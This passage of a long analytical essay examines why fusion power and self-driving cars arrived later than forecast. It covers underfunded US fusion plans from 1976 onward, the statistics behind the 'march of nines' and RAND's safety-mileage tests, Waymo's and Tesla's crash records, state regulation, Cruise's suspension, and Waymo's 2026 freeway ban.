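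Helion replied on its website that its machines recover electrical energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that they finish each pulse before the nuclei have time to cool. Lawson noticed in 1955 that if a pulsed reactor recovers a share η of the heat left in the plasma at the end of each pulse, the product of density and time it needs is multiplied by 1 − η. The benefit depends heavily on the exact figure, since a machine that recovered 90% would need only a tenth as much, while one that recovered 80% would need twice that. Helion also plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which produces fewer neutrons but needs about 18 times the triple product of deuterium and tritium to ignite, so recovery has to make up a much larger shortfall. Neuhauser notes that the company publishes less about its research than its competitors do. Outsiders could judge the dispute far better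 if Helion published how much electricity Polaris takes in and returns in each pulse.

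## Fusion: forecasts that depended on money

Fusion planners' most carefully worked-out dates depended on governments paying for a particular series of machines, and governments did not pay. A common explanation for the delay is therefore that fusion lacked money rather than ideas. The budget records support part of this explanation.

### The 1976 plan

The best example is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the US fusion program. ERDA's planners did not control their budget, so they described five paths, or "Logics", at different levels of funding. The goal was a demonstration reactor, a power plant close enough to a commercial one for industry to take over.

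| Path | Approach | Demonstration reactor | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at a fixed level of effort | Possibly never | Not given |
| Logic II | New projects wait until money is available | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III (reference case) | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Many problems tackled at once | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
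| Logic V | Every reasonable request granted immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Faster paths would have cost less in total, except for the fastest one. Logic IV was cheaper than Logic II because the government would have paid the laboratories' running costs for 12 fewer years. But its spending would have peaked at $1.3 billion a year, compared with $855 million for Logic II.

In the reference case, Princeton's TFTR tokamak would start up in 1981, an ignition test reactor in 1985 and an experimental reactor producing net electricity in 1991. Work on each of the last two reactors in the series would begin in the year its predecessor was finished, leaving almost no time to learn from one machine before committing to the next.

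The planners expected the pace to depend on physics and engineering results as well as money, and they intended to rate the tokamak's prospects as good, fair or poor in 1979. On the reference budget, optimistic results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, and pessimistic results would delay it until 2005. If the results were poor, the plan gave no date, and officials would reassess the tokamak in 1982. Physics alone could move the date by ten years, compared with a gap of 15 years between the fastest and slowest funded paths.

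### What Congress paid

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reports that the administration then chose a slower and cheaper schedule than the reference case, with a demonstration reactor no earlier than 2005 to 2010. A congressional committee called the slippage "unacceptable" and authorized more money, but Congress never came close to the reference budget. The table compares that budget with actual appropriations, converted to 1978 dollars using Rowberg's inflation adjustments.

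| Fiscal year | Reference case ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 | 79% |
| 1982 | 755 | 322 | 43% |
| 1984 | 648 | 303 | 47% |
| 1990 | 746 | 173 | 23% |
| 1996 | 852 | 108 | 13% |
| Total, 1978–1998 | 15,514 | about 4,540 | 29% |

The budget peaked at $471 million in 1984 in cash terms, but in 1977 after inflation, so real spending was already falling when Congress passed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*. Congress declared in the act that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". It set a goal of a large engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant around 2000, and said that funding would have to double within seven years. The Energy Department, which had replaced ERDA, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's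 *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

The Act left funding to later annual budgets. GAO, the government's auditor, found in *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) that funding by 1983 was 24% below the level Congress had envisioned. For 1988 the Act implied $788 million, but Congress appropriated $335 million.

By then the Energy Department had dropped the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It had also stopped building a facility to test how well materials withstand intense neutron bombardment. Its research director told GAO that the facility could have gathered the necessary data in three to five years. The smaller neutron source running at Livermore would take between 500 and 2,000 years.

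The government cut the large machines next. Livermore had built a giant magnetic mirror, a straight tube with strong magnets at each end to reflect the plasma back. According to IFP, the government mothballed it the day after construction finished, then canceled it in 1986 without running an experiment. Officials canceled TFTR's planned successor in 1990 and a cheaper replacement in 1991. A third design, the Tokamak Physics Experiment, would have cost about $700 million, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (1995), an advisory agency of Congress. It ended when Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in 1996, from $373 million to $244 million. TFTR itself closed soon afterward.

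In 1990, leaders from five American fusion laboratories made a second conditional forecast in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy*. They thought a demonstration plant could run in 2020 if the annual budget rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s. By their count, the country had spent $11 billion on fusion since the program began, compared with ERDA's 1976 estimate of $36 billion, in 1990 dollars. They hoped to reduce that estimate to $29 billion by relying more on other countries. In 1990 dollars, the program received about $320 million in 1995 and $205 million in 1996.

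### When the condition does not hold

The passing of 1998 and 2020 neither refuted nor vindicated these forecasts, because both dates assumed far more money than the program received. The lack of a reactor fits the 1976 planners' warning about their lowest path, but it does not show that any of the better-funded paths would have worked. The dates for those paths remain untested, so people can cite them indefinitely as proof of what more money would have achieved.

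Someone who simply wanted to know when fusion power would arrive needed a second estimate, of whether the money would come. Leaving out the small chance of success without it,

P(reactor by 1998) = P(money comes) × P(reactor by 1998, if the money comes).

The reference case required Congress to fund the program in full for 21 years in a row. If Congress had a 95% chance of doing so each year, given that it had done so every year before, the chance of all 21 payments would be 0.95²¹, or 34%. With a 90% chance each year, it would be 11%. At either rate, even a forecaster with no doubts about the physics should have bet against a reactor by 1998.

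The 1980 Act was a different kind of forecast because Congress both set the date and controlled the money. Missing the goal was a failure, but it is better evidence about Congress's commitment than about plasma physics.

### Whether the money would have been enough

The best evidence for the underfunding argument is that the triple product stopped rising when no government paid for the next tokamak in the 1990s. That machine, the successor to the big tokamaks of the 1980s, would have been large enough for fusion to supply most of the plasma's heat. The 1976 planners had warned that at the pace of Logic I a practical fusion system "might never be built". IFP reports that American funding has stayed below even that path since its peak in the 1980s. Rowberg thought that with full funding, a demonstration plant could possibly have been running on the planned dates.

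But the program was already behind when it still had money. In the early 1980s the world was spending nearly $1.3 billion a year on fusion, yet TFTR, Europe's JET and Japan's JT-60 all failed to break even that decade. The Energy Department had expected TFTR to do so in 1986, and it never did. TFTR had also started up about 18 months late and cost $314 million, compared with $228 million in the 1976 plan. Full funding would have made these early results matter more, because the ignition test reactor was due in 1985, a year before Princeton's researchers accidentally discovered how to double TFTR's confinement time.

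The planners' prices also look much too low. They allowed $800 million for the experimental power reactor, or about $2 billion in 2000 dollars. ITER, which will not generate electricity, had an official cost of $22 billion by 2024. Even if prices have doubled since 2000, ITER's cost is more than five times what the planners allowed. Some of the difference comes from building one machine with dozens of countries, but $15 billion seems very unlikely to have bought everything on the 1976 list. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that a prototype power plant was still expected to take tens of billions of dollars and several decades.

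The National Ignition Facility is evidence for both sides. It opened in 2009 instead of 2002, cost $4 billion instead of $2.1 billion, and then took 13 more years to reach ignition. A large budget did not keep it on schedule, but steady funding allowed researchers to continue after their simulations had failed, until they reached ignition. Tokamak researchers never had a similar period of steady funding to work with a machine big enough to ignite its plasma.

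Robert Hirsch raised a more basic objection, that the money had gone to the wrong design. Hirsch took over the US fusion program in 1972, championed TFTR and set the 1976 planning in motion. By 1985 he considered the tokamak an impractical reactor, with "fatal flaws" in its complicated geometry that years of research had not addressed. Fusion Power Associates' *Hirsch Critiques US Fusion Program* (2002) summarizes a talk that year in which he argued that the ring shape and the shielding needed to protect the magnets from neutrons would make tokamak plants too large and expensive to compete with fission.

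If Hirsch was right, a bigger budget would have led sooner to a power station that nobody wanted to buy. *Bob Hirsh's Attack of the Tokamak* (2015), an angry reply from within the field, dismissed his criticisms as "diatribes" against the most successful concept in magnetic fusion. The tokamak has been the most successful at confining plasma, but that does not answer Hirsch's objection about cost.

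Lack of money may have worsened the problem Hirsch described. In 1983 GAO warned that mirror machines had fallen at least three years behind tokamaks for lack of funding, and that the government might be committing to the tokamak too early. Tokamaks later took up roughly 85% of the American program, according to *Fusion Research with a Future* in Issues in Science and Technology. A program with more money could have tested more designs, though nobody knows whether any would have done better.

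Herman (1990), in *Fusion*, wrote that fusion scientists had never blamed a lack of government money for the absence of a reactor. That is hard to reconcile with the plan that laboratory leaders published the same year, which made its date depend on larger budgets. On balance, a lack of money explains why the next tokamak did not follow in the 1990s, but the cost overruns and the missed breakeven make it doubtful that full funding would have produced a demonstration plant by 1998.

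### Why the funders left

Fusion budgets rose and fell with worries about energy. Annual US funding grew from about $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, helped by the tokamak's early results and the oil crisis. Between 1981 and 1986 the price of oil fell by almost 70% after inflation, and a new source of energy no longer seemed urgent.

President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted private companies to develop energy technology and the government to confine itself to basic research. It spared fusion at first, requesting $460 million for 1982, more than the year before, while the request for renewable energy fell from $654 million to $242 million. Steep cuts to fusion began with the 1986 budget.

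Companies did not fill the gap. Industry representatives told GAO that the costs and risks were too high for a large commitment until someone had built a prototype showing that fusion could be profitable. But by then the government was planning to leave that prototype to industry.

Longer forecasts also made fusion harder to fund. In 1984 members of a House committee expressed concern when the Energy Department told them that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks the prospect of paying for another 40 or 50 years was probably a major reason Congress turned the program toward basic science. Slow progress therefore reduced the program's funding, which slowed progress further, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay came from each.

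Laser fusion gained funding in the 1990s because it also had a military use. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons early in the decade, and its weapons laboratories wanted a way to study similar conditions without full-scale explosions. The laser fusion budget rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999, just as Congress was cutting magnetic fusion. Lasers were no closer to producing electricity, but they were useful for weapons research in the meantime. A tokamak that falls short of a power plant has little use outside plasma physics.

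### What private money can test

Private investors have since put large sums into fusion. Companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026), including $863 million by Commonwealth Fusion Systems and $465 million by Helion. The figures come from a survey of 56 companies by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, which put the total raised so far at $14.2 billion. That total is up 650% since 2021 (Marshall, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, 2026).

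Counts of fusion funding differ. A European survey of 77 companies had already found €13 billion (about $15.2 billion) by September 2025, 53% of it in the United States (American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025)). Two months earlier, the trade group had counted only $9.8 billion at 53 companies, including some public money.

Even the larger figure is well below the funding the 1976 plan depended on. The plan's reference case would cost about $38 billion in 2000 dollars, and more in today's. The planners also meant to concentrate most of their later spending on a few large machines, while the private money is spread over dozens of companies with competing designs.

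The new money can help show whether plasma performance stalled because nobody had built the next machine. SPARC, Commonwealth's tokamak, was about 75% complete in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026), which noted that no start-up had yet reached breakeven. If SPARC falls far short of its design, the underfunding argument will look much weaker, because a well-funded team will have built the missing machine and found another obstacle. Success would not prove that a bigger budget would have been enough in the 1990s, because SPARC depends on powerful superconducting magnets that engineers could not have built then.

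SPARC also cannot settle Hirsch's objection about cost. That would require a plant that sells electricity and survives years of neutron damage. About 70% of the companies in the 2026 survey expect the first commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). These dates are conditional forecasts too, since most of the companies have not yet raised the money for a power plant. If early machines disappoint, private investors can withdraw funding faster than Congress did.

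## Self-driving cars: why rare failures took a decade to remove

Self-driving cars looked nearly finished because they performed well in demonstrations, but for a long time they still failed too often for a taxi service.

### From demonstrations to a driverless service

In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, why self-driving had taken so long (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Karpathy dated the first demonstrations to the 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. The Pentagon held races for self-driving vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and Google started its project in 2009. In about 2014 a friend at Google took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto in one of its cars. The ride was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Google's project, by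 then a company called Waymo, opened its driverless service to the public about six years later.

A perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe, because most driving is easy. According to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, Americans suffered about one reported injury for every 1.3 million miles driven in 2013 and one death for every 92 million. A ten-mile demonstration is therefore very unlikely to include the kind of event that makes driving dangerous.

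The events are also varied. Communications of the ACM lists animals, aggressive drivers and motorcyclists who ride between lanes of traffic. In one accident, a Tesla's cameras failed to pick out the white side of a truck against a bright sky. Drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first with a glance, which engineers find hard to teach a computer.

People who run a demonstration can also choose the route, weather and time of day, but a taxi company has only partial control over these.

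### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. In his experience, every nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there and had more to go.

Suppose a car starts with one serious error every 10 miles, where a serious error is one that would probably cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Its makers want one per million miles, close to the rate at which driving injures people in the United States. They need to cut the error rate tenfold five times, and we assume each cut takes two years. The last column of the table applies each error rate to 3.9 million miles, Waymo's average weekly driverless mileage in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert, 2026,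 *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

| Years of work | Miles per serious error | Chance of an error-free 10-mile ride | Errors per week in a fleet of Waymo's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 37% | 390,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 90% | 39,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 99% | 3,900 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 390 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 99.99% | 39 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 4 |

The car's error rate halves about every seven months throughout the project, much faster than fusion's triple product ever doubled. This steady exponential progress still takes ten years to reach the goal because the error rate started 16.6 halvings away from it. If the makers aimed to match the human death rate instead, they would have to cut the error rate almost another hundredfold, which would take about four more years.

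A passenger would notice very little of this improvement. After four years, 99 rides in 100 are free of serious errors, and the next six years of work affect only the remaining 1 in 100. A single perfect ride is also weak evidence of how reliable a car is, because it is 90% likely in a car that makes a serious error every 100 miles and almost certain in one that is 10,000 times more reliable.

The numbers in the example are invented, but they are close to Karpathy's experience of two or three nines in five years, or 20 to 30 months per nine. He gave this as an impression and offered no measurements.

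It is optimistic to assume that each nine takes equal work. Under Wright's law with an exponent of 1, total effort has to grow tenfold for each tenfold improvement. Self-driving could easily have followed that pattern, because engineers fix the common problems first and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. That distance would have given engineers about 1,300 examples of an error that occurs every 1,000 miles, but only about one example of an error that occurs every million miles.

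Simulation helps because engineers can replay a rare event many times with small changes. By early 2022 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 20 billion in simulation. But a simulation contains only the kinds of surprise its designers have recorded or imagined, so companies still had to drive on real roads to find new ones.

Waymo also made the task easier by letting its cars contact a remote worker for information about their surroundings in unusual situations. A car that detects a situation it can't handle and stops safely causes a delay instead of risking a crash. Karpathy suspected that people were more involved than passengers realize, though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system.

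### How many miles it takes to prove safety

A company also has to find out how safe its car is, which gets harder as the car improves. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving this would take. If a car has a fatal crash with probability F in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, the testers must drive far enough that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. This gives

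n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. For the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 self-driving cars at the time.

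The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. The other rows below allow for some failures and ask for more precise answers.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
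| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling cars. Only a large driverless service could log enough miles to show statistically that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers, so a company would have to open the service without that proof. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) made the same point to general readers. Software updates make proof harder still, because miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the current one.

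Companies had to rely on other evidence at first. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can give engineers reasonable confidence, but they cover only crashes that human drivers have already had.

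Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about four million short of RAND's figure. That figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that in September 2025 a motorcycle struck a Waymo from behind as the car was entering a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in the hospital. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that total around April 2027, and it would pass the test then if nobody else had died.

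RAND's test does not account for who caused a crash. Its benchmark also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo has not published a comparison of death rates, because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

### Waymo's safety record

Crashes that injure someone are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. It puts the reduction at 95% for crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

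The study counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports it must file under federal rules. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. For both Waymo and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

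Several of these choices could favor Waymo, so it is worth checking how much they matter:

- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries includes no such adjustment.
- **Empty cars.** Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%.
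- **Conditions.** The cities have little snow, and the comparison does not adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
- **The human drivers.** The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged from each crash report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than people and 81% fewer injury crashes.

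The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways, which the study did not cover, account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets they use, but we can infer little from it about other roads.

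The remaining crashes also look different from those of human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, and the company's statistics show the same pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

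Most of the mistakes Waymo's cars made involved stopping in a bad place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely, but more than two minutes later an SUV swerved to avoid it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Stopping is usually the safe response when the software cannot interpret a situation, so engineers have to train it to detect the rare places where stopping is dangerous.

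### How quickly rides grew once the cars were ready

Waymo's ride numbers grew much faster than its early history would have suggested. It gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Weekly rides therefore doubled about every five months. By May 2026 Waymo had given 20 million rides in total, and Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) reports that half of them came in the previous seven months.

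The growth also led to a new exponential forecast that missed. eWeek calculated that Waymo could well reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if the trend continued. Waymo's ten million rides in seven months averaged only about 330,000 a week. The forecast extended a real trend in the right quantity, but growth slowed soon afterward. By then, reliability was no longer the only limit, because adding rides also required more cars and permission to operate.

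### What improved

Better sensors, learned software, more data and detailed maps all contributed to Waymo's progress, but it is hard to say how much each helped. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. On the latest version, short-range lidars measure distances to within centimeters, which helps near pedestrians and car doors that are opening, and the radar tracks the speed and size of objects (Waymo, 2026).

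Combining several kinds of sensor can reduce failures more cheaply than using one very good sensor. If a camera and a lidar each miss one hazard in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard only once in a million. In practice the gain is smaller, because heavy rain can affect both at once.

Engineers once trained driving systems largely to recognize particular objects, such as signs and potholes, which took a lot of data. Waymo now uses one large model, trained on several kinds of data, as the basis for the driving software, the simulator and a "critic" that evaluates the driving. Its maps record lane markings, signs, curbs and crosswalks, so a car has each street's layout before it arrives. The maps make driving easier but limit the service to places Waymo has mapped.

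### Tesla's camera-based approach in late 2026

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi that entered service in September 2026, has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Omitting those sensors makes the vehicle cheaper. Tesla trains its software on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain responsible for them, which gives it far more chances to record unusual events. Karpathy, who helped build the system, considers Tesla's strategy more scalable than Waymo's and thinks Waymo got ahead early because it could load its cars with sensors.

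In August 2026, Waymo published a list of objections to other approaches to self-driving, without naming Tesla. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Waymo calling the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system a "false summit", because a human backup prevents the car's mistakes from having their full consequences. Waymo also distrusts software that uses a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), its head of onboard software says that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car in traffic can't refresh and try again.

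Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that a car with "weak sensing" reaches a safety ceiling long before it drives better than people (Electrek, *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, 2026). If he is right, further software work will do little to make camera-only cars safer once they reach that ceiling. Dolgov competes with Tesla, and Tesla's own record will be the best test of his claim.

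Tesla's record without supervision is still short. In July 2026 its AI chief said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the average American rate, that distance would produce about 0.3 reported injuries, so an ordinary driver would probably have had none.

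Tesla's driverless mileage then grew quickly, reaching 558,000 miles in its best week by late October, including 438,000 in Austin. Musk declared victory in Austin because Waymo had averaged 406,000 miles a week there, but that average dated from the spring, and Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla nationwide.

More driving brought more crashes. Tesla's Cybercabs had eight in their first two months (Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). That number alone is misleading because the crashes differed in severity. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and that the two with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board. More worryingly, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead,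 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, found that robotaxi crashes in federal reports had risen faster than miles driven.

Tesla has shown that cars with only cameras can run a driverless taxi service, but it hasn't yet shown that they are as safe as Waymo's or as human drivers. At 558,000 miles a week, its cars could cover RAND's minimum for assessing injury rates, 3.9 million miles, in seven weeks if nobody got hurt. The minimum for death rates, 275 million miles, would take more than nine years, or much less if the fleet keeps growing.

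## Self-driving cars: permission, cost and expansion city by city

A car that drives safely can't work as a taxi until a government allows it on the road and somebody pays for the fleet. Either requirement could have delayed robotaxis even if the software had been ready on time.

### Who gives permission

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states decide who or what may drive them. No federal agency has to approve driving software before a company uses it on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate cars already in use and order a recall.

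The federal standards matter most for cars without a steering wheel and pedals, because for years several of the standards were written for cars with a human driver. NHTSA could exempt up to 2,500 cars per manufacturer each year. General Motors applied in 2018 for an exemption for the car it had promised to mass-produce in 2019, but never received one. Ford's planned robotaxi would have faced the same obstacle. Waymo avoided it by adding sensors to ordinary cars and keeping the steering wheel. Tesla now runs cars with no steering wheel in Texas, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Federal rules may therefore have delayed cars without ordinary controls, but they did not prevent a robotaxi service.

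State rules vary much more. In California, a company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers, charge fares and expand into new areas.

Arizona requires far less. According to the US Department of Energy's summary, under an order the governor signed in March 2018, a company that wants to run cars with nobody inside must send the state transportation department a written statement that the cars meet the state's requirements. The cars must meet federal standards, obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the driving system fails (Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles*). Phoenix New Times' *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving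 Cars* (2018) wrote that even this order ended "the era of unfettered self-driving car companies", because the governor's 2015 order had been looser.

Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars if they were insured, carried a data recorder and could obey traffic law. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. Texas did not require state authorization until May 28, 2026 (Texas DMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026)). The change followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

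### Did light rules bring early service?

If permits had been the bottleneck, driverless taxis should have appeared soon after a state allowed them, and Arizona and Texas should have had them well before California.

Arizona did get a public driverless service first, but only about two and a half years after its rules allowed one. Waymo received a state permit to run a ride-hailing service in early 2018, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and the governor's order followed within weeks. Waymo was not yet ready to offer the public driverless rides, and did not do so until October 2020. At least 13 companies have obtained Arizona's permission to test or operate self-driving cars, but very few have ever offered the public a driverless ride.

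Regulation explains the delay in Texas even less well. In 2015 Google gave a ride in Austin that it called the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, launched the city's first driverless taxi service in December 2022. That was more than five years after the Texas law and six months after California approved Cruise's paid service in San Francisco. Waymo did not offer public rides in Austin until 2025.

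Location and climate complicate the comparison. Google and Cruise were based near San Francisco, which gave them a reason to start there. Phoenix's dry weather makes driving easier, so Arizona's early start may owe as much to its climate as to its governor. But neither factor explains why Waymo waited so long in Arizona after it had permission.

Permission matters more once the cars are ready. California's utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August 2026, according to Hubbard. By September 2, Waymo was opening its San Diego service to the public, Compton reported. The gap of less than three weeks suggests that the permit was one of the last things Waymo needed in San Diego.

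Legal liability seems to have been a smaller obstacle than people feared. Communications of the ACM suggested that ethics and liability might be the greatest hurdles. Rinehart thought the legal worries were overblown, because product liability law had handled earlier inventions such as cruise control and companies had settled a series of cases since the first death in 2018. Waymo expanded despite open questions about liability, which supports Rinehart's view.

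### Cruise

Cruise lost its permission and then its funding, so both regulators and investors could be blamed for its failure. In September 2022 it had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco and planned to have 5,000, according to The Conversation. The city's transportation authority complained that Cruise's cars stopped without warning in traffic lanes and drove into emergency scenes, including fires. NHTSA opened an investigation that December.

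On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, but the software had not detected where she was.

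Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to review the episode found that employees had meant to play the full video but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they did not point out what the officials might have missed. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

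The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the risk to the public and the missing information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas. It resumed driving in those two states in 2024, with people at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take.

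The suspension badly damaged Cruise, but a robotaxi business was still possible in California. Waymo operated in San Francisco under the same agencies throughout, and it was growing quickly when General Motors gave up. Cruise had lost its permits because of a rare technical failure and the way its staff reported it. General Motors then decided that fixing the business would cost too much.

### The freeway ban and recalls of November 2026

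Waymo also had trouble with permits in 2026. After its cars drove into active freeway construction zones on May 18, it stopped using freeways. In June it recalled thousands of robotaxis that could drive past ramp-closure signs (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It resumed freeway rides at the end of July.

The same failure soon recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's filing lists eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Three of Waymo's cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing.

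The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on November 11. The agency's spokesperson called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that the corrections after May had not stopped the incursions (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction covers driverless testing as well as passenger service (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the restriction is lifted (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets, and it still tests on freeways with a specialist in the car.

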